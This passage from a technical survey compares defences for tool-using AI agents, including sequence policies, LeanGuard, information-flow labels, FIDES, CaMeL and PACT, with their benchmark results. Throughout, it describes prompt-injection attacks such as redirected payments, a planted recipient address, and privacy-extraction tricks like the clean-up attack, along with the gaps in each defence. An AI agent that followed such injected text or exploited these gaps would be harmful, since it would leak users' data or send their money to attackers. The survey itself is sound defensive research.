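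These cases are illustrations and don't show how common such violations are. By definition, a better step-level monitor can't detect them, because the missing information is not in the step. For a rough sense of scale, *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers tested 20 open-source agent applications and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool. That figure is at best an upper bound on the violations that stateless inspection can't catch, because an attack that needs two tools may still include one call that a stateless rule would block.

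A guardrail can enforce the daily limit on purchases by keeping only a running total, without recording where any value came from. Several systems take this intermediate approach, keeping a history of the run without tracing the sources of each argument.

### Rules over the order of calls

Tiffany and colleagues' system, Sapien, specifies which sequences of calls are permitted. As in Conseca, a language model writes a new policy for each request. The policy is a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of sequences, with tool calls as its symbols:

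- `read_inbox . send_email` means read the inbox, then send an email
- `read_inbox + read_calendar` means do one or the other
- `search_web*` means search any number of times
- `A || B` means do both subtasks, with their steps interleaved in any order

Sapien permits a proposed call only if the calls so far, followed by this one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence. Under the first rule, it denies send_email at the start of the run and allows the same call once the agent has read the inbox.

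A policy can also store the result of a call and compare later arguments with it. For the refund, the policy requires the agent to call list_transactions first. It then allows send_money only if the recipient and amount appear in the past week's transactions. If an injected email tells the agent to pay someone who isn't in those transactions, the policy blocks the payment.

This rule is close to a provenance check, but it compares values without tracing their origin. An attacker who sent the user one dollar last week would appear in the transaction history and pass a test that accepts any recent sender. The rule would not show whether the agent chose that recipient because of the user's request or because of an injected instruction.

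Interleaved subtasks make it harder to know which result a later call should match. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and reply to a question from Bob. The agent searches the inbox twice, and the policy doesn't restrict the search terms, so either search could belong to either subtask. Sapien keeps both interpretations. When the agent proposes to forward a message, Sapien discards any interpretation in which the message is not the Acme invoice, and denies the call only if none remains.

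Sapien handles open-ended requests by leaving a gap in the policy. If the user says "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", the first policy permits only fetching the page. The policy writer then reads the page and fills the gap with rules for the tasks it lists. Progent also lets a model revise its policy after reading tool results, but Sapien fixes in advance which result may shape the new rules. Anyone who can edit the list can still add a malicious task. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user has delegated the choice of tasks to that page.

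When code can't test a property, a policy can use a language model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. An attacker may fool that model, but its answer can only add a restriction. Fixed rules still govern the recipient and the order of calls.

Tiffany and colleagues measured security by checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and that every yes-or-no question received the answer the attacker wanted. On AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A list of permitted tools, written separately for each task, ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%.

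The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools. Sapien ruled out 64.6% of the 212 attacks, while the tool list ruled out 32.4%. Tiffany and colleagues wrote the Toolathlon attacks to use tools that the user's task also needs, and a list of tool names can't stop such attacks. Most AgentDojo attacks, by contrast, need some tool that the task does not.

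Tiffany and colleagues describe the tool list as Conseca-style, but unlike Conseca, it doesn't limit arguments. Part of Sapien's advantage therefore comes from restrictions that a stateless policy could also impose, such as a fixed recipient. The comparison doesn't separate that part from the benefit of keeping history.

Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien. On AgentDojo, they finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than with no policy. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks, each run with four models, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. Many failures came from wrong guesses about data that the policy writer had not seen. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's prompt, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

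### One level for the whole session

A simpler form of state is one sensitivity level for the whole session. Schneider and colleagues propose this in their Dynamic Security Control Compositor. Each tool has a policy that states the most sensitive data it handles, from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted. The policy also states whether the tool sends data outside the organisation and which parts of the network it may use. Before the session starts, the system combines the policies of all the tools in the chain:

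- session level = max(input level, level of tool 1, …, level of tool *n*)

Adding a tool can raise this level but never lower it. The system rejects any chain whose level is Confidential or higher if at least one tool sends data outside. It therefore rejects a chain that combines a tool that reads Confidential documents with one that makes requests to outside websites, though each tool is acceptable alone.

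The system checks the whole set of tools together because testing every pair would not be enough. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but the three tools have no zone in common.

During the run, the system also tracks the sensitivity of the data the agent actually touches, and this level too can only rise. If the next call would violate the policy at the current level, the system revokes the session before the call runs.

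Schneider and colleagues tested the first phase on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. In the default mode, every tool must be cleared for the highest sensitivity in the chain, and the system rejected 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode, which drops the clearance requirement but keeps the limit on sending data outside, rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These figures measure how strict the rules are, since the system rejects a combination whether or not the agent would have misused it.

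The rule on outside transmission can be too strict in the copy example. If the organisation classifies the inventory as Confidential, the rule rejects any session that both reads the inventory and uploads something, so the user can't publish even the original report. Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting long workflows into smaller sessions. This would help if the agent could do the local checks in one session and the upload in another, but not if the task needs both kinds of data together.

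### Facts from the live system

Some verdicts depend less on the order of calls than on the current state of a database. A customer may cancel only their own orders, and an airline may refuse to cancel a flight that has already left. The call's arguments can't establish who owns the order or whether the flight has left, because the agent wrote them.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, get these facts from the application. When the agent proposes a call, trusted software takes a snapshot of the application's data and combines it with a journal of earlier events. LeanGuard then evaluates the policy, which its authors wrote in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. It allows the call only when all four conditions hold:

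- at least one permit rule applies
- every applicable requirement is satisfied
- no applicable rule forbids the call
- every check runs without an error

The last condition matters when data is missing. Without it, a rule such as "the order has not been shipped" might count as true just because the system couldn't find a shipping record.

Three operators refer to the journal. "Previous" tests the preceding relevant event, "once" tests whether something happened earlier, and "since" tests whether a condition has held continuously since an earlier event. A policy can apply them to one customer or one order, so that reading somebody else's order does not satisfy a requirement to read this one. LeanGuard also records an approved call before it runs, so if the connection fails and nobody knows whether a refund went through, the agent can't simply issue it again.

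In the paper's retail example, an attacker uses an injected note to claim that the customer has approved an exchange and to tell the agent to charge the price difference to a gift card. LeanGuard does not accept text from tool results as evidence. It blocks the call because the journal contains no confirmation from the customer and the gift card is not on the account. LeanGuard stops the attack without tracing where the card number came from.

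Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 data-changing calls that the policy forbade, and with it they carried out none. The task success rate was 70.9% when LeanGuard reported to the agent which rule had failed, and 72.7% for the unguarded agents. The difference was not statistically significant.

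On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the success rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8% for indirect prompt injection and from 57.9% to 5.9% for attacks typed directly into the prompt. However, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents no permission to change data in this test, and success on benign tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of the protection may therefore come from blocking every change. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they seldom require changing data. There, success on benign tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

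Sankar and colleagues prove that LeanGuard's decisions match the formal meaning of its policies. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the policies or in the software that reads the application's data. In the τ²-bench runs, a separate model call simulated the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect confirmations.

This approach works well when the application already stores the relevant fact, such as who owns an order in a shop's database. An ordinary file system does not record that scratch/report.txt came from data/servers.csv. A guardrail could compare the two files before the upload and catch an exact copy, but it would miss an encoded copy.

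### Following the copies

A history rule can handle the original example by looking for the copy in the log:

- block upload(*f*) if copy(inventory, *f*) happened earlier

It allows the first upload and blocks the second. Now suppose the agent copies the inventory to scratch/tmp.csv and then copies that file to scratch/report.txt. No command copies the inventory directly to the report, so the rule allows the upload. Another rule can cover this case:

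- block upload(*f*) if copy(inventory, *x*) and later copy(*x*, *f*) happened earlier

A chain of three copies needs another rule, with two intermediate files, and each longer chain needs its own. Merging, renaming and archiving files add more variants. Sistla and colleagues make this criticism of Dogwood, an Amazon Web Services system that extends Cedar with rules about past calls. They classify it as able to follow data only over a fixed number of steps.

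A broader rule could block every upload once the agent has copied the inventory anywhere. This covers chains of copies of any length, but it also blocks harmless uploads. In the same example, the agent later copies a public template, templates/status.txt, to scratch/status.txt and uploads it. The rule would block that upload even though the file has no connection with the inventory.

The remaining option is to keep a set *S* of files that contain data from the inventory:

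- at the start, *S* contains only the inventory
- after copy(*a*, *b*), add *b* to *S* if *a* is in *S*, and otherwise remove *b*
- block upload(*f*) if *f* is in *S*

Each copy passes the mark on, so the same three lines cover any chain of copies, however long. The table compares the rules on four uploads, the first and last of which are harmless.

| Rule | Report before any copy | Report after one copy | Report after two copies | Unrelated status file |
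|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless: allow uploads to this site | allows | allows (wrong) | allows (wrong) | allows |
| Stateless: block uploads of report.txt | blocks (wrong) | blocks | blocks | allows |
| History: block direct copies of the inventory | allows | blocks | allows (wrong) | allows |
| History: block all uploads after the inventory is copied | allows | blocks | blocks | blocks (wrong) |
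| Marks on files | allows | blocks | blocks | allows |

The set also handles overwriting. If the agent replaces the report with a clean file, the second line removes the mark and the user can publish again. A history rule that checks only whether the agent ever copied the inventory to the report would keep blocking publication. LeanGuard's "since" operator could express the exception, but a policy author would have to remember to include it.

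Rules that name each step need a separate pattern, but Sapien's tests are Python functions that can examine a list of stored results, so a test could in principle follow the copies from file to file. It would reconstruct the set *S* from the log at every upload, which amounts to tracking lineage.

Such a reconstruction works only if the log records the copies. If the agent runs a script that copies the inventory internally, a log of tool calls may record only the command that started the script. Tether, a monitor built by Sistla and colleagues, therefore runs each command in an isolated copy of the file system and uses the program's requests to the operating system to infer what the program copied.

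## Labelling data and the agent's context

The marks on files in the inventory example are a simple form of information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where the data may go. An argument written by a language model is harder to label than a copied file, because anything the model has read could have influenced the argument.

### Label, combine, check

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article from June 2026, divides the method into three steps:

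1. Every piece of data that enters the agent gets one label for integrity and one for confidentiality.
2. When the agent derives new data from old, the new data gets the combined label of all its sources.
3. Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with the rules for that tool, then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

The way of combining labels comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), written for conventional computer systems. A lattice is a set of labels with an order, written ⊑. Any two labels in it have a join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at least as high as both. Here, a higher label means tighter restrictions. The simplest lattice for integrity has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U:

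- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, so a summary that draws on the user's request (T) and a stranger's web page (U) gets the label U.

The check uses the same order. Each tool parameter has a highest permitted label, and a value passes if its own label is no higher. The first section's rule for send_email becomes a limit of T for the recipient and U for the body.

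For confidentiality, a label can list the people who may read the data. The join is then the intersection of the lists, because anyone who reads the combined data could learn something from each source. A full label is a pair, and each half combines separately:

- (U, public) ⊔ (T, private) = (U, private)

### A public issue and two emails

In Microsoft's first case, a coding agent works for an employee who has access to a public and a private repository. An outsider opens an issue in the public repository, asking for information from the private one to be added as a comment. The employee then tells the agent to handle the issue.

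| Step | Label of the new data | Label of everything read so far |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | (T, public) | (T, public) |
| The agent reads the public issue | (U, public) | (U, public) |
| The agent reads the private code | (T, private) | (U, private) |
| The agent proposes a public comment | | blocked |

The policy forbids an agent that has read both untrusted and private data from posting publicly. The order of the two reads doesn't affect the join. If the agent works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, it can finish without asking anyone.

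These labels are only as reliable as the rule that assigns them. Microsoft labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted, so a stranger's bug report that an employee pastes into a private issue would count as trusted.

The second case has no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered email in his inbox. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has written to ask about them. The agent reads both emails and drafts a reply to Marco:

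- readers of the reply = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the result, so the agent may not send the reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply. The label {Alex} also excludes Priya, so after reading both emails the agent would need permission even to thank her for the figures.

Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages allows a message if the agent's context is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content. Otherwise, it requires a person's approval. The first condition is a form of robust declassification, which permits the release of secret data only when nothing untrusted could have caused it. An injected instruction cannot meet this condition because reading it makes the context untrusted. However, if the same policy governed Alex's mailbox and both emails counted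 as trusted, it would let the agent send the sales figures to Marco.

### One label for everything the model has read

Costa and colleagues begin with a basic planner, where the planner is the part of the agent that chooses the next action. It keeps a single context label for the whole conversation, and four rules determine how labels spread:

- new context label = old context label ⊔ label of the new message
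- label of the model's reply = context label when the model wrote it
- label of a tool call and of each argument = label of the reply that proposed it
- label of a tool's result = label of the call ⊔ labels of its arguments ⊔ labels of the data the tool reads

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise evil.com, email the summary to boss@company.com and then book a meeting room. The policy requires a trusted context for sending email and making bookings, but not for fetching pages.

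| Step | Context label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | T | |
| The model proposes web_fetch(evil.com) | T | allowed |
| The text of the page enters the context | U | |
| The model proposes the email to the boss | U | blocked |
| The model proposes the room booking | U | blocked |

Both calls fail, even though the user typed the boss's address and the booking has nothing to do with the page. The one-bit taint lock blocked ordinary programming work in much the same way. This over-tainting lasts for the rest of the session because a join can never lower a label. A separate rule for each argument would not help, because the recipient and the body get the same label. A policy that accepts an untrusted body but not an untrusted recipient would still block the email.

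Costa and colleagues accept this because they have no exact way to track labels through a language model. The method may label trusted data as untrusted, but not the reverse. More permissive methods estimate which messages influenced the reply, but the researchers leave them out for simplicity. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case as label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

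### Keeping untrusted text out of the context

A planner's context stays trusted if the planner never reads untrusted text. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two language models, a privileged one that plans and calls tools and a quarantined one that processes untrusted content and has no tools. The privileged model refers to untrusted content through variables, names that stand for stored text.

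Costa and colleagues build on this in their full system, FIDES, which Microsoft has since begun adding to its products. When a tool returns a result, the host compares each field's label with the context label. If a field would raise the context label, the host stores it and gives the planner only a variable name. The planner still sees the trusted fields, which often help it decide what to do next.

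For example, a user asks the agent to send the top three emails to a colleague as a Slack message. The agent makes two calls:

1. read_emails(number=3)
2. send_message(to=colleague, message=#read_emails_0)

The planner sees the variable name in the second call but not the emails. When the host dispatches the call, it replaces the name with the stored text, which is still labelled U. The decision to send and the recipient are labelled T because the planner produced them in a trusted context. A policy can now allow an untrusted message but require a trusted recipient, which was impossible when every argument inherited the same label.

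If the user wants a summary instead, the planner passes the variable to the quarantined model and gets back a second variable containing the summary. If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the quarantined model can't carry it out because it can't call tools. The email can still spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty. A policy could require the outgoing message to be trusted, but then the agent could not send any summary of untrusted email.

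Hiding text from the planner doesn't work when the planner needs to read it to complete the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of calls and the same final response would work whatever the data contain, and data-dependent otherwise. "Check my email for a meeting request, and if there is one, add it to my calendar" is data-dependent. FIDES lets the planner read the contents of a variable, but this raises the context label and may prevent the agent from adding the calendar entry.

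Constrained outputs offer a way to reveal less. The planner asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request and permits only true or false as an answer. It opens that answer, then asks the quarantined model to extract the details of the meeting into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. The label of the opened answer includes its type, and the types form a lattice of their own, ordered by how much information they can carry:

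- true or false ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

An answer with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source where it would reject text, since one bit is too small to hold an injected instruction.

The attacker still has some influence, because they can invent a meeting in an email and supply its details. The type label also doesn't show how many answers the planner has received. Joining two true-or-false labels gives another true-or-false label, so a planner that makes forty such queries can receive up to forty bits of information and still have the same label as after one query.

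### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI models that newer ones have since surpassed. The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo's user tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack. The last column is the unweighted average of the other four.

| Model and planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
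| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Over-tainting roughly halved the number of completed tasks, as the second and fifth rows show. FIDES recovered 8 percentage points of the completion rate with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, but o1's rate was still about 23 points lower with FIDES than with no checks.

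The basic planner did better than FIDES in the travel application. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no secrets leak, so FIDES gained little from hiding text in variables, and GPT-4o often mishandled those variables. Banking is hard because 43.8% of its tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5% of workspace tasks. Many of these banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and the policy blocks them as intended because an attacker could have written the file.

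Without policy checks, the attack succeeded 152 times against the basic planner and 21 times against FIDES. With checks, Costa and colleagues count no successes against either. AgentDojo's own scoring still recorded three for FIDES, which the researchers examined by hand and rejected. Across all the planners, they rejected cases in which the policy stopped the call after the benchmark had counted it, the policy allowed the action, or the injection changed only the agent's written answer, for example by making it tell the user to visit a certain place. FIDES does not try to prevent changes to the written answer, so the count of zero applies only to attacks that break its policies.

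Two choices made the test easier than a real deployment. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task in the benchmark targets it, so they knew in advance where attacks would appear. The main policy for consequential tools also checked only whether the decision to call the tool was trusted, not how the arguments were labelled. If the planner had passed send_money an account number that the quarantined model extracted from a stranger's bill, this policy would have allowed the payment.

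*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports much weaker results for FIDES, comparing it with its own tracker, NeuroTaint, on 400 scenarios. Of the 140 scenarios in which no untrusted data reached the sink, FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 and NeuroTaint in one. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 cases in which untrusted data influenced the run by changing which steps the agent took. These figures come from the NeuroTaint project's own implementation of FIDES, so they are better evidence that over-tainting happens than of how often it does.

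The missed cases match a limit that Costa and colleagues acknowledge. Their formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers data that moves directly from one place to another. If the same sequence of tool calls runs from two starting states that differ only in their secret data, the public data will be the same at the end. The guarantee does not cover what an observer can infer from the choice of calls. For example, an agent that messages a supplier only if sales have risen reveals the rise without copying any sales figures. A stronger guarantee, noninterference, would cover such cases, but enforcing it would essentially mean forbidding every tool that writes public data once the agent has used a tool that may read a secret.

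### Counting the approvals a person has to give

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparing FIDES with an agent that has no checks. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot already ask users to approve most consequential calls. They therefore reran AgentDojo and counted how many approvals each agent needed on the tasks it completed, and how many tasks it completed without any. The team, which includes several of the FIDES researchers, also built a new planner named Prudentia. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

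| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, a person approves every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with a context label | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Even the crude context label is an improvement on this measure, because the agent can skip an approval whenever its context is still trusted. The comparison favours labels over universal approval, but it matters less to developers who would otherwise use a model as the judge and ask people for approval only occasionally.

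Prudentia gives its planner the context's label and each tool's policy, and the planner must justify opening a variable before it does so. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. Suppose a harmless email lists ten tasks that each need a trusted context. If the planner opens the email without this endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the host relabels it as trusted and the agent carries out all ten tasks without further approval.

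Endorsing the email is a single decision that makes all its instructions trusted, including any eleventh one hidden in it. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any call that an injection caused. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which suggests that this assumption is optimistic. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar shortcut for releasing secrets, because whether a disclosure is appropriate often depends on the particular message and recipient.

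With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). The advantage was clearest on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites. Its tasks only require the agent to upvote or comment on a post, which it can do without reading the untrusted text. Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site.

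### CaMeL fixes the program first

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) goes further than FIDES in separating the plan from the data. Its privileged model writes the entire program before any tool returns a result, whereas FIDES chooses its actions one at a time. Willison regards CaMeL as an improved version of his own pattern.

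Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The privileged model receives the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. Whenever the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks a quarantined model to extract it. Here is a simplified version of their example, in which the agent has to tell Bob about a meeting:

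```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The interpreter attaches capabilities to every value, which are tags that record where the value came from (its sources) and who may read it (its readers). Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call and returns a reason.

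Suppose an attacker posts in the channel. A message telling the agent to delete its files does nothing, because the program has no line that deletes files and the quarantined model can't add one. It is more dangerous if the attacker writes that Bob's address is eve@evil.com. The quarantined model may return that address, and the third line of the program would then send the message to Eve without any change to the plan. Willison's original pattern does not stop this by itself, but CaMeL can, because it keeps the channel listed as a source of the value of `email`, and a policy can refuse a recipient that came from there.

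That policy would also block Bob's real address, since both addresses have the same sources. The agent can only complete the task if the policy treats the channel as trusted, the user approves the call, or the address is available from a more reliable source.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reconstructs CaMeL in a small formal language and proves that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that tests as trusted. The theorem guarantees the labels, but someone still has to write policy rules that use them. In the paper's worked example, a quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address correctly keeps its untrusted label. The check passes anyway because the policy tests only the subject and the body.

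CaMeL's plans can include branches and loops, so a result can decide which of several prepared steps runs next, but it can't add a step that the privileged model didn't write. Kolluri and colleagues contrast this with FIDES, whose planner may open a variable and plan again, though doing so taints the context. If a user asks for whatever is on a to-do list to be carried out, CaMeL can't write the program before it knows the tasks. FIDES can read the list and continue, but it then needs approval for any call that requires a trusted context.

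Kolluri and colleagues report that task completion on AgentDojo falls by up to 30%, a single figure covering both systems. They attribute the fall to policies that block certain actions even when there is no attack.

A complete program also makes it possible to check a plan before running it. Nikolaou and colleagues do this in CaMeLoT, an extension that converts the plan into a diagram of every path it could take. It labels each variable by origin, in the order trusted, user, untrusted and quarantined model, and a derived value gets the highest label among its sources. A program called a model checker then tests rules such as this one:

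- on every path, whenever the plan calls send_direct_message, the recipient is trusted

The plan for Bob's meeting breaks this rule, so CaMeLoT can reject it before reading any messages. The checker also returns the path that caused the failure, which the privileged model can use to repair the plan. In another example, a plan would cut a computer off from the network without the approval that company policy requires. CaMeL would detect this only when it reached that step, possibly after a long investigation, whereas CaMeLoT can have the model add an approval step before the plan runs.

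The diagram treats the number of times a loop runs as unknown, so it may include paths that could never occur, which makes some safe plans fail the check. While the plan is running, CaMeL still has to test conditions that depend on actual values, such as the list of people who may read a document.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists other gaps. An observer may learn something from how long a program takes to run, even if every data flow is allowed. The paper also calls for a machine-checked proof that secret data can affect public output only through authorised channels.

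### Privacy leaks without an injection

Most of this work assumes that an attacker plants instructions. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, study people who simply ask an agent for information they shouldn't have. In their September 2026 study, Jane's agent holds the mental health diagnosis of a man named Mark, and his former wife Emily tries to obtain it. The researchers devised three attacks:

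- In the workspace attack, Emily shares a document that has a blank section for Jane's professional notes. The agent fills it in as ordinary collaborative work.
- In the clean-up attack, Emily lists true and false claims about Mark and asks for the incorrect ones to be deleted. The agent writes nothing secret, but the entries that remain reveal the truth.
- In the two-channel attack, Emily asks by email for a reply that says only "completed", while a shared page asks the agent to enter the full details there.

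The clean-up attack shows that deleting text from a shared page has to count as a sink. A guardrail that inspects only outgoing messages would miss the deletion.

Their defence, FlowSeal, labels each sensitive record with its owner and intercepts every tool call. Once the agent has read such a record, FlowSeal raises the agent's context label, and writing to anyone outside a list of trusted people needs a further check. A separate language model then checks whether the proposed output is safe to release. It receives only the protected records and that output, not Emily's conversation with the agent, so she can't argue with it directly.

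Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with several prompt-based defences. One tells the agent to verify who is asking and to get consent before sharing anything. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. The first three rows give the share of sensitive items that leaked.

| | Consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace attack | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Clean-up attack | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two-channel attack | 43.8% | 2.2% |
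| Benign tasks completed | 44.7% | 72.4% |

With FlowSeal, the agent leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items across all the attacks in the study. With the prompt that preserved the most utility, it completed 75.9% of the benign tasks but leaked 54.7% of items in the clean-up attack. FlowSeal's leakage in the workspace attack stayed below 2% when the researchers replaced the agent's model with GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack leaked 34.7% of items past a different defence and none past FlowSeal.

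Shim and colleagues did not run FIDES in their study. They argue that it would be vulnerable because its enforcement depends on the agent's language model. This seems to conflict with the FIDES paper, which describes a deterministic policy engine that checks labels before each call.

FlowSeal depends heavily on a language model. When a rule that always blocks replaced its checking model, leakage in the workspace attack was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the benign tasks. Every recipient in the test was outside the trusted list, and the data owners ignored requests for permission. With a rule that always allows, the agent completed 79.4% of the tasks and leaked 24.9% of items. The labels ensure that a check takes place, but the system is usable because of the model's decisions. FlowSeal's proof of confidentiality therefore excludes cases where the model wrongly classifies an output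 as safe.

The benign tasks also required no sensitive information, so they provide little evidence about legitimate sharing. Shim and colleagues tested this separately, with owners who consented whenever the agent asked. With FlowSeal, the agent delivered only 32.7% of the authorised items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with the prompt-based defences. Much of the shortfall arose because the agent asked for consent less often with FlowSeal, an average of 0.71 times per run compared with 0.92 to 1.01 with the others.

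## Setting a trust rule for each argument

In the summary-and-email example, a single context label blocked the message to boss@company.com because everything the agent wrote after reading the page counted as untrusted. FIDES and CaMeL avoid this by keeping the page away from the planner. PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), the guardrail by Fan and colleagues, lets the agent's model read the page and then checks each argument of the next call against its own trust requirement.

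### Roles and levels of trust

PACT keeps a contract for every tool. For each argument, the contract gives a role, a minimum level of trust, a set of forbidden origins, any obligations to meet before the call runs, and the procedures that may grant an exception. It also sets the trust level of whatever the tool returns. There are six roles:

| Role | What the argument does | Typical names | Default minimum trust |
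|---|---|---|---|
| Target | decides where the action goes | recipient, url, path, account | USER |
| Command | decides what runs | command, a query that changes data | TRUSTED or USER, depending on the tool |
| Credential | carries a secret | token, password, api_key | TRUSTED |
| Content | carries the text or data | body, summary, report | EXTERNAL |
| Selector | picks an object | id, filter | depends on the tool |
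| Control | changes how the tool behaves | mode, overwrite, dry_run | a conservative default |

The levels of trust form a single scale:

- TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL

TRUSTED covers constants the agent's own software supplies, and USER covers what the user typed. TOOL_OUTPUT covers structured results from internal tools. EXTERNAL covers web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services. A higher level here means fewer restrictions, the opposite of the lattice in the previous section. By default, even a password the user types into the chat is not trusted enough for a credential argument.

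An argument's name does not reliably indicate its role. A "query" is content when it goes to a search engine but a command when it changes a database, and a "path" may be a file's location or just a piece of text. Each tool therefore needs its own contract, which a developer can write by hand or a program can draft from the tool's schema. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested automatic role assignment on 150 arguments from six third-party connectors. The program missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing roles, and in the paper's system an argument with a missed role does not get the strict check.

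### The tag on each value

Every value in a PACT run carries a tag with three parts: the set of sources that contributed to it (*O*), its trust level (*τ*) and its unmet obligations (*B*). When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

- merge(⟨*O*₁, *τ*₁, *B*₁⟩, ⟨*O*₂, *τ*₂, *B*₂⟩) = ⟨*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(*τ*₁, *τ*₂), *B*₁ ∪ *B*₂⟩

A sentence that mixes the user's words with text from a web page therefore has both origins and the level EXTERNAL.

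Before a call runs, the monitor tests each argument *v* against its entry in the contract. If *τ*ᵐⁱⁿ is the minimum trust, *F* the set of forbidden origins and *R* the set of required obligations, all three of these conditions must hold:

- *τ*(*v*) ≥ *τ*ᵐⁱⁿ
- *O*(*v*) ∩ *F* = ∅
- every obligation in *B*(*v*) ∪ *R* has been met

One failed condition blocks the whole call, unless the contract specifies an exception. If every argument passes, the host runs the tool and PACT tags the result as the contract requires.

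### The same email, benign and attacked

Suppose the contract for send_email treats the recipient as a target with a minimum trust level of USER, and the body as content with a minimum of EXTERNAL. The user asks the agent to email a summary of evil.com to boss@company.com. The web_fetch call passes because the user typed the page's address, and PACT labels the page's text EXTERNAL. In the attacked run, text on the page causes the model to address the email to Eve instead.

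| Argument | Minimum trust | Benign run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | USER | boss@company.com, from the user: passes | eve@evil.com, from the page: fails |
| Body | EXTERNAL | summary of the page: passes | summary of the page: passes |
| Verdict | | allow | block |

In the same example, PACT's default rule for targets stops the agent from following a link on the page even if the user wants it to, because the link's address has the level EXTERNAL and web_fetch requires USER. A looser contract for web_fetch would allow the call, but injected text could then determine which pages the agent visits.

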